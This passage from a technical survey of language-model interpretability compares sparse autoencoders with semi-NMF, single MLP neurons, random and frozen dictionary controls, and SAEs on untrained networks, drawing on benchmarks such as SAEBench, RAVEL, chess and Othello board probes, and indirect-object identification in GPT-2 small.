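Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they always used fewer than 500 parts and that they relied on a language model as judge. On 50 examples, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

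#### Shared neurons

The parts also show how one neuron can contribute to several related concepts. In a set of sentences about dates and times, the parts for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases.

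A core neuron can look polysemantic because it responds to seven different words, the names of the days, but this does not require superposition. The seven days are built from a shared core and seven private groups of neurons, so they take up at most eight directions in a space of thousands of neurons.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later used semi-NMF to find the parts specific to a concept, then edited the MLP's weights to erase them. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision models, rated semi-NMF as effective at separating concepts. It also reported that semi-NMF, like ordinary SAEs, gives different parts on repeated runs and loses information in reconstruction. Large-scale comparisons of semi-NMF with SAEs remain scarce, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

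In *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), the three researchers behind the original study and new co-authors scaled up by changing the method. They divided the residual-stream activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten local directions of variation, and steered by moving an activation toward a region's center. The median steering score was roughly double that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with one layer as an exception. Prompting the model scored higher than either method.

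The regions also did well on RAVEL, which tests whether a method can edit one fact about a city without changing the others. On the continent task in Gemma they scored 85.7%, against 71.7% for an SAE and 70.0% for PCA, and the centers alone scored 86%. These gains are evidence about the shape of features more than their number, because a method that treats concepts as places in activation space beat one that treats them as directions.

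### Single neurons on the standard tests

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the SAEBench suite on MLP neurons. They treated each neuron as a latent and its output direction as the latent's direction. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten strongest neurons on each token. The scores below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

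| Units | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.699 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 1.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.798 | 0.679 | 1.000 |

The SAE leads slightly on the first two measures. Keeping ten neurons almost eliminates its lead in interpretability, perhaps because weak activations are the hardest to describe. The probing scores do little to distinguish the methods, since even untrained neurons score within 0.05 of the SAE.

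Reconstruction separates the methods more clearly. All the neurons together reproduce the MLP's output perfectly, because the output is computed from them. Ten neurons explain only 16% of its variance, while the SAE explains 70%. The SAE was not limited to ten active latents, so the gap is not a fair measure of its advantage, but a few neurons do not summarize the output well.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing their source, and could interpret 14 neurons, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Most of the 27 interpretable transcoder latents responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word.

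Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) refined the neuron baseline in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In current models, a neuron responds to one input direction when its value is positive and to another when it is negative, so they counted each neuron as two units and kept only the strongest units on each token. These units matched or beat transcoders at sparse probing in all eight comparisons, perhaps partly because many transcoder latents are near-copies of neurons.

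The neurons did fail on bigrams, which are specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them. The best neuron for each phrase distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it, with an average AUC of 0.988 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the text that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder latents, the top text contained it 75.6% of the time. The neurons were evidently responding to something broader that correlated with the phrase in the test data, and the AUC did not reveal this.

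A learned dictionary therefore has entries for rare, specific features that no single neuron is devoted to. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these features as separate units. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as a transcoder latent's, but that the neuron's coherence drops once weaker activations are included. Both findings are consistent with an MLP having more features than neurons, but they don't prove it.

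### Circuits made of neurons

Probing and description are only ways of observing a network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to produce a behavior. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a model's behavior on a task. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B should, for instance, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

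They traced each circuit in three steps:

1. Pair each sentence with one whose subject has the other number, such as "The parent", and estimate how much each unit contributes to the gap between the logits of the two verbs.
2. Keep the k units with the largest estimated contributions over 300 such pairs.
3. On 40 new pairs, set every other unit to its average value and measure how much of the gap survives.

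The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness,

(g_circuit − g_none) / (g_full − g_none),

where g is the logit gap with the circuit intact, with every unit at its average, or in the full model. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. In that case a complete circuit should leave a score of 0.

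Earlier circuit studies had found neurons much less efficient than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The first was to use the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline "neurons". The nonlinear function acts on each actual neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons during training. The output matrix then mixes the neurons, so the output coordinates have no such special role. Switching to the actual neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller.

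Arora and colleagues' second choice was to estimate contributions with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients, because earlier work had found that method noisy in deep models. Integrated gradients moves a unit in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradient along the way. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, so it needs only one gradient calculation. The researchers used this simplified network only to choose the units and tested the circuits in the original model.

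With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and neurons were about as efficient as latents from SAEs trained on the MLP's output. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, and widening the SAE from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents in the smaller model made little difference. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, whereas neurons have no reconstruction error.

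Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so Arora and colleagues also traced a question that takes two steps of reasoning, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. From these they picked by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Picking neurons by hand makes the full circuit look tidier than it is, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

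They conclude that every new dictionary method should be compared with MLP neurons. Comparing it with the MLP's output coordinates is not enough, as the hundredfold difference shows. Selecting the neurons by activation alone, as one prominent study of transcoder circuits did, is also not enough, because a poor selection method can make good units look bad.

### Good neurons and superposition

Even if single neurons work about as well as SAE latents, the network may still use superposition to represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, because each MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each MLP and 2,304 dimensions in the residual stream, a fourfold ratio that Ye and colleagues describe as typical. The neurons' output directions v₁, v₂, … are therefore already an overcomplete dictionary, even without an SAE.

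Suppose three neurons respond to f₁, f₂ and f₃ respectively, and each writes its feature's direction into the plane. There is no superposition among the neurons, because each feature has its own axis. In the plane, however, three features share two dimensions, and if all three neurons fire equally, their outputs cancel to zero. An experimenter who studied only the neurons would find them perfectly interpretable and miss this interference.

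Neurons that work well as features weaken the case for learning a dictionary of the MLP's activity, and for superposition among the neurons themselves, the setting that Bricken and colleagues studied. They are not evidence against superposition in the residual stream, where most SAEs are applied. Even if every neuron in Gemma-2-2B represented its own feature, a single MLP would write four times as many features to the stream as the stream has dimensions.

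The interference can be mild. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. If 50 other neurons were as active as a given neuron and wrote in random directions, their combined interference along its direction would typically be about √50 × 0.021, or 15% of its own contribution.

The neuron count does not prove superposition either. Any 9,216 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space must overlap, whatever they represent. If neurons mostly work in groups, as in the weekday example, there could be far fewer features than neurons, and perhaps fewer features than dimensions. To prove superposition, researchers would have to show that later layers use more directions separately than the residual stream has dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B that means more than 4,096 directions, but the circuit for subject-verb agreement involves about 200 neurons.

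## Random dictionaries and untrained networks

PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and single neurons all use structure in the network or its activations. Random controls remove some of that structure. If an SAE scores just as well after the removal, its score is not evidence for the structure that was removed.

### What each control removes

An ordinary SAE result depends on three things learned in training: the network's weights, the directions in the SAE's decoder, and the patterns in its encoder, which determine when each latent fires. Researchers have randomized or scrambled each one. An SAE's "frozen" weights keep their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains as usual.

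| Control | Network | Firing patterns | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Random | Learned | Learned |
| Frozen encoder | Trained | Random, with learned thresholds | Learned |
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Learned | Random |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Learned | Learned, but close to a random start |
| Shuffled decoder | Trained | Learned | Learned, but attached to the wrong latents |
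| Random dictionary | Trained | Random | Random |

None of these controls reduces the number of latents, so a random dictionary is as overcomplete as the SAE it replaces. The comparisons therefore test the recovery claim much more than the superposition claim. A trained SAE could outperform every control in the table even if the network had fewer features than dimensions.

### Recovering known directions

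Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known directions. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions.

Much of the gap arises because some features occurred far more often than others. The rarest appeared about three times in a million samples and the most common about six times in a hundred. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 297 directions, almost all of them common. Since the 297 most common features made up about 60% of all feature occurrences, an SAE can miss 91% of the directions and still capture most of the variance.

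Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match.

Korznikov and colleagues describe this as their simplest setting, but it has 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. With 20 features active at strength 1, the activation's projection onto an inactive feature's direction is typically about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will have a projection above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. Even an encoder that projected onto the exact feature directions would therefore pick out mostly inactive features.

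The SAEs in the Gemma-2-2B experiments have 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 features active. For these sizes, the same calculation gives about 80 active features and 5 inactive ones, so the recovery rate in a real network could be much higher than 9%.

The TopK SAE was the exception, with 43% recovery. Korznikov and colleagues consider this an artifact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B the frozen controls came about as close to TopK SAEs as to the other designs. But TopK also did best when they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations whose features are correlated and partly hierarchical. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage therefore does not depend on the features being independent.

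### Frozen SAEs on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary and frozen SAEs on real activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension and was trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
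|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers drew the random directions differently for the two frozen decoders. In the uniform version, every direction was equally likely. In the other, used for the paper's main results, they sampled according to the covariance of real activations, which made high-variance directions more likely. That version is not fully random, because it uses the same information as PCA.

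The paper's headline claim, that the controls match trained SAEs, combines results from different controls. It cites scores for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The frozen decoder with matched covariance scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.66 on probing.

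The soft-frozen decoder also came closest in interpretability. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, though some of those had surprisingly specific descriptions, such as names of sports teams. A random pattern with a high threshold fires only on the few activations that match it best, and these probably often come from similar text.

Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one, across both models, all three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. Each version had only three seeds, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

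Many of the near-ties on RAVEL come from layers where the test barely distinguishes working dictionaries from failed ones. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the controls scored 0.491 to 0.509, while an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. On Llama, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

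This is probably because the edit changes only the last token of the entity's name, and by these later layers the model may already have copied the relevant fact to later tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same effect in a spelling test, where changing a token's latents no longer matters once the model has moved the information to later tokens. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is therefore the informative case, and both frozen decoders did much worse than the trained SAE there.

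### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that matched trained SAEs at editing in layer 12. Its directions start at random, and training may move each one as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. If r is the starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the decoder can learn

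d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

which also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The latent can therefore have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to r. Training can turn almost any latent to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature has still learned a lot about it.

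They also tightened the limit. The last row below adds the uniform frozen decoder, which cannot move at all.

| Lowest permitted cosine | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

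Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the probing and editing scores change between 0.80 and 0.95, but the change from 0.95 to fully frozen is more informative. Allowing a learned component of just 0.31 closes about three fifths of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the trained SAE, and about three quarters of the gap on RAVEL, so the learned part of the direction evidently matters for both.

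The same geometry affects their argument that SAE training is "lazy", meaning that it reduces the loss without moving the directions much. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a small turn from a random start can be enough to pick up a useful component.

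Still, the soft-frozen results imply that a good RAVEL score shows, at most, that a dictionary's directions are roughly right. A dictionary of latents with a similarity of about 0.6 edits facts as well as a trained SAE, although a latent with that similarity would not count as having recovered a feature in the artificial test.

### Scores that ignore the directions

Freezing the decoder hardly affected single-latent probing, and a control by David Chanin in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* explains why. Chanin took a trained Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. He also built a random dictionary with thresholds set to match the SAE's L0.

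| Version | Probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random dictionary | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder directions destroys any link between a latent and its direction, but the probing and interpretability scores stay the same because both tests use only the latents' activation strengths, which come from the encoder. The RAVEL score collapses because that test decodes the edited latents back into an activation. When the decoder is frozen instead, the encoder can still learn, so a good probing score is weak evidence about whether the directions matter.

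The random dictionary also scored well above chance on these tests, so chance is too low a baseline for them. A probe restricted to five random latents reached 74% accuracy, which might have looked like a modest success without this control.

Korznikov and colleagues are therefore right to warn that good reconstruction and high scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability cannot establish that an SAE has found the network's directions. But trained SAEs do outperform random ones, contrary to the stronger reading of their paper. With fully frozen directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.57 or less, and the RAVEL score fell most of the way to that of an edit that does nothing. Learned firing patterns also matter, since the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.73 on five-latent probing, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE.

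### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues left the SAE alone and randomized the network. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active latents per token. They compared the trained network with four alternatives:

- the network as it was before training;
- a network whose weights they redrew at random, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix;
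- the same randomized network with its trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output matrix restored;
- the trained network with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that the same word never has the same vector twice.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues originally titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They revised the title and conclusion to cover only the metrics, and now say that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

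An untrained network does contain something for an SAE to find. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own embedding, while the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions. The embeddings alone therefore supply far more directions than dimensions, with one active at each position. Multiplying by a random matrix preserves this structure. If x = Dz, where z is sparse, then

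Wx = (WD)z,

which is the same sparse code with different directions. A latent that responds to a single token may therefore describe an untrained network correctly, even though the network has learned nothing. Replacing the embeddings with noise removes the token's identity, which fits with the noise control's failure.

Heap and colleagues also tested whether random networks make data look sparser than it is. They passed Gaussian noise, which contains no sparse features, through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the output. At a given explained variance, the SAEs needed only slightly more activity than when the input consisted of real features in superposition. An SAE can therefore produce an accurate, sparse reconstruction without any sparse features in the input, which is a direct problem for the superposition claim. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the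 embeddings matter more in transformers.

#### Replies

Critics answered that the interpretability scores were similar because untrained networks yield latents that are trivial to describe. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that "activates on this token" is about the easiest description for a language model to check. The commenter looked at three sampled latents from randomized networks, and all three fit that description.

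In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a control on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized networks, it was usually lower and did not grow in the same way. An average interpretability score does not show this difference because a latent that responds to a single token can score as high as one that represents an abstract property.

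Karvonen and colleagues replied with a wider set of tests. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the trained and untrained Pythia-1B. The trained network's SAEs did much better at sparse probing but only slightly better at automated interpretability. They scored interpretability by asking a judge which passages activate a latent, instead of by fuzzing. On the tests with labeled concepts, the untrained network's SAEs did about as well as the raw coordinates of the residual stream, or worse. Both sets of SAEs clearly beat the raw coordinates in automated interpretability.

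The probing result is partly due to differences between the networks themselves, not just their SAEs. A probe on the whole residual stream was 94% accurate in the trained network and 84% in the untrained one, where the SAEs therefore had less information to work with. Still, the probing result shows that tests with predefined concepts can distinguish trained from untrained networks when automated interpretability barely does. SAEs on chess-playing networks also did considerably better with trained weights than with random ones.

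### Noise and reversed rankings

All these comparisons depend on how reliable the scores are, which Chanin checked partly by running each test five times on the same SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on layer 12, the best frozen decoder scored 0.029 below the trained SAE in single-latent probing, which is within Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035 for single runs. Probing with five latents is less noisy, with a threshold of 0.012, and there the gap was 0.052.

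Chanin found a more serious problem in the spurious correlation removal test, which Karvonen and colleagues also used in their reply. The experimenter trains a probe on biographies in which, for instance, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can rely on either profession or gender. Zeroing the N latents most closely tied to gender should then make the probe better at recognizing professions in balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement achieved.

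Chanin tested the score on artificial activations with 16,384 known feature directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and compared them with an ideal dictionary, which contained 4,096 of the true directions and always gave their exact strengths. With N = 10, the standard setting, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than the ideal dictionary. With N = 500, SAEs whose directions were closer to the truth tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).

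Targeted probe perturbation, the related test on which ICA beat SAEs at small N, had almost no correlation with the truth at N = 10. At N = 500, scores on both this test and spurious correlation removal fell over the course of training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, as if training made the SAEs worse. In Karvonen and colleagues' reply, the trained network's SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal and the untrained network's SAEs scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, but neither result deserves much weight given these problems with the tests.

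Sparse probing passed this check more convincingly. On concepts that involved the dictionary's features, the rank correlation between the probing score and the accuracy of the directions was between 0.48 and 0.87. This fits the shuffling result, because SAEs that learn better encoders usually learn better directions too. But the test stops distinguishing good dictionaries from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 (an angle of about 56 degrees) to 0.79.

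Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds requires no labeled concepts. If SAEs recover the network's own directions, different runs should find largely the same ones. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which such runs shared only about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the agreement between runs with the agreement expected from random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the directions learned in different runs remained within 1.5% of the random level.

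## Tests in which the true features are known

Researchers can test the recovery claim only indirectly on an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of the network's features. An SAE may score well because the test is lenient, or badly because the network never represented the concept. Both problems are smaller when researchers know in advance what the SAE should find. Board games and one well-studied language task come close, since they determine much of what a network has to represent, though not which directions it uses. When researchers generate artificial activations, they choose both the features and their directions.

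### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models whose only input is lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". One was trained on 16 million human chess games, the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The chess model outputs a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position of the pieces from its activations, so it must represent the board in some form.

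This gives the researchers a list of properties to look for. In chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the activations after layer 6, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents. Some were standard SAEs and others were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

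They scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage measures whether single latents match single properties:

1. Turn each latent into a yes-or-no classifier that is "on" above some fraction of its highest value, trying ten fractions from 0 to 0.9.
2. For each property, compute the F1 score of every such classifier. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the property holds).
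3. Keep the best F1 for each property and average over all properties.

Board reconstruction can use several latents for each property. For each property, the researchers used 1,000 games to list every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a piece stood on a square whenever any latent listed for that property was on, and computed the F1 score of the predicted board. The table shows the best score for each method.

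| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In chess, the scores for the untrained network are close to zero, whereas automated interpretability scores are nearly the same for trained and untrained language models. SAEs evidently capture something the network learned about the board.

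Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. If such a latent is on in a fifth of the positions with a pawn on e4, its precision for the pawn is perfect but its recall is 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33. A handful of these latents can still locate the pawn in most positions, so the dictionary can represent the board without having one latent per piece and square. The network itself may use configurations, or the SAE may have combined separate features because doing so takes fewer active latents. The study cannot determine which, since the true directions are unknown.

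The comparison with probes has a similar limit. A probe learns from labels and reads all 512 coordinates, while coverage allows only a single latent learned without labels. The probe's advantages explain part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.98. Reconstruction is the closer comparison, and by that measure the SAE still misses some information about the chess board that a linear classifier can read.

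#### The starting-square mask

A network's activations can also seem to encode the board when they encode only how far the game has gone. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a token's position in the transcript is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the scoring. For an SAE trained after layer 1, where probes find very little information about the board, this lowered the reconstruction score from 0.52 to 0.01. The score of the linear probe on the later layer barely changed, from 0.99 to 0.98.

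Some strategic properties have the same weakness. An SAE on the untrained network reached a reconstruction score of 0.75 for the right to castle and 0.95 for whether the player still has a queen. Both are partly predictable from the move number or from the text, since castling has its own notation. But the untrained network's SAE scored 0 for whether the player is in check, while the trained network's scored 1. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent of the mask in the benchmarks for ordinary language models, where a latent might also seem to track a concept while responding to a surface cue.

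The probe scores also help avoid blaming SAEs for missing concepts that the network doesn't represent linearly. SAEs detected forks and pins poorly, with coverage of 0.38 and 0.33, but the probes also reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so the network may not represent these concepts linearly.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The chess and Othello networks only predict moves. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) looked for a known answer in a general language model, GPT-2 small. They used the name-completion task mentioned earlier, called indirect-object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

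Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads that solve the task. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Roughly, some heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others copy the other name. The three attributes that matter are therefore the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

#### A dictionary made of averages

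Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. For each value, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. For Mary as the indirect object, for example,

u(object = Mary) = (average of x over prompts with Mary as object) − x̄.

Names and word order vary independently across the prompts, so the subject and the order average out. In data where the attributes are correlated, the averages would mix them, and the researchers recommend least-squares regression instead. An activation is then approximately

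x ≈ x̄ + u(object) + u(subject) + u(order),

with just three active entries. To change Mary into Mike, the experimenter subtracts one vector and adds another:

x − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Mike).

The researchers then checked whether the edit had the same effect on the model as putting Mike in the prompt. They ran the model on a prompt that contains Mike, copied its activation into the original run, and recorded the next word. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the dictionary edit produces the same next word as this copied activation. It was above 80% for edits to the object and the order. The test is not very informative for the subject, because the unedited model usually produced the same next word already.

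This check justifies using the averages as a reference, since one can compute an average for any label, including labels that play no role in the network's computation. The check does not show that the averages are the network's own features. Makelov and colleagues also tried other sets of attributes, such as pairs of a name and its position, and found that none worked better.

#### Editing with an SAE

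An SAE has no latent labeled "Mary", and it may represent her with several latents, each for a different context. The researchers therefore choose which latents to edit separately for each prompt. They can remove latents that are active in the original activation and add latents that are active in the target, with at most k changes in all. A greedy search picks the changes that bring the result closest to the target activation. With k = 2, an SAE edit can swap one latent for another, just as a supervised edit does.

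A swap can succeed without separating anything. An SAE with a latent for every combination of object, subject and order, about 100,000 in this task, could replace the entire activation by exchanging a single latent. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the activation an edit removes. They gave each active latent the weight

zᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b_dec) / ‖x̂ − b_dec‖²,

which is its share of the reconstruction, so the weights sum to 1. A good edit reaches high accuracy while removing about as much weight as the supervised edit does.

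#### How the verdict changed

In the 2024 preprint, SAEs clearly lost the comparison. Standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task could edit word order, but could edit the object only slightly. Standard SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. SAEs trained on the task with a frozen decoder did much worse than fully trained ones, and about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

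Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, that their original choice of SAEs had understated how well the method could perform. With better training and selection, gated SAEs nearly matched the supervised edits at k = 2, and TopK SAEs limited to three active latents did better still in most cases. The published version of the main paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), therefore describes gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with the supervised dictionary and standard SAEs as markedly worse. The frozen decoder remained significantly worse than the trained one.

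The later result is better evidence about what SAEs can do, but its procedure used labels. The follow-up chose the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint of its gated SAEs by how close their edits came to the target activations, which is nearly the quantity under test. The limit of three latents matches the number of attributes. The competitive SAEs were all trained on 20,000 prompts from this one task, whereas practitioners usually use SAEs trained on general text.

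#### Control without a match

Good edits did not always come from directions that resembled the supervised ones. In the follow-up, the cosine similarity between SAE directions and the class averages was substantial for the indirect object and fairly low for word order. Gated SAEs edited better than standard SAEs even though their similarities were slightly lower.

Word order has only two values, but the SAEs tended to spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small subset of prompts that had no evident meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model whose data form two round clouds. One latent per cloud would be enough to describe the data, but a wide SAE with suitable random latents reached a lower loss than this two-latent solution at any sparsity penalty. This held even with unlimited data, so more training data would not prevent this kind of splitting.

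SAEs also missed a feature that the network uses, so a missing latent is poor evidence that the network lacks the corresponding feature. In one attention head, removing either the subject's name or the indirect object's name changes the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs trained on that head had many latents for individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects. The vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, more latents for subjects appeared in the dictionary.

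### Artificial activations with realistic structure

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measure recovery of the directions themselves, using activations generated from 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbor averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B's.

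They also gave the features some structure that language plausibly has:

- Frequencies fall off as word frequencies do, from common features to ones active in about one sample in 2,000. About 34 features are active at a time.
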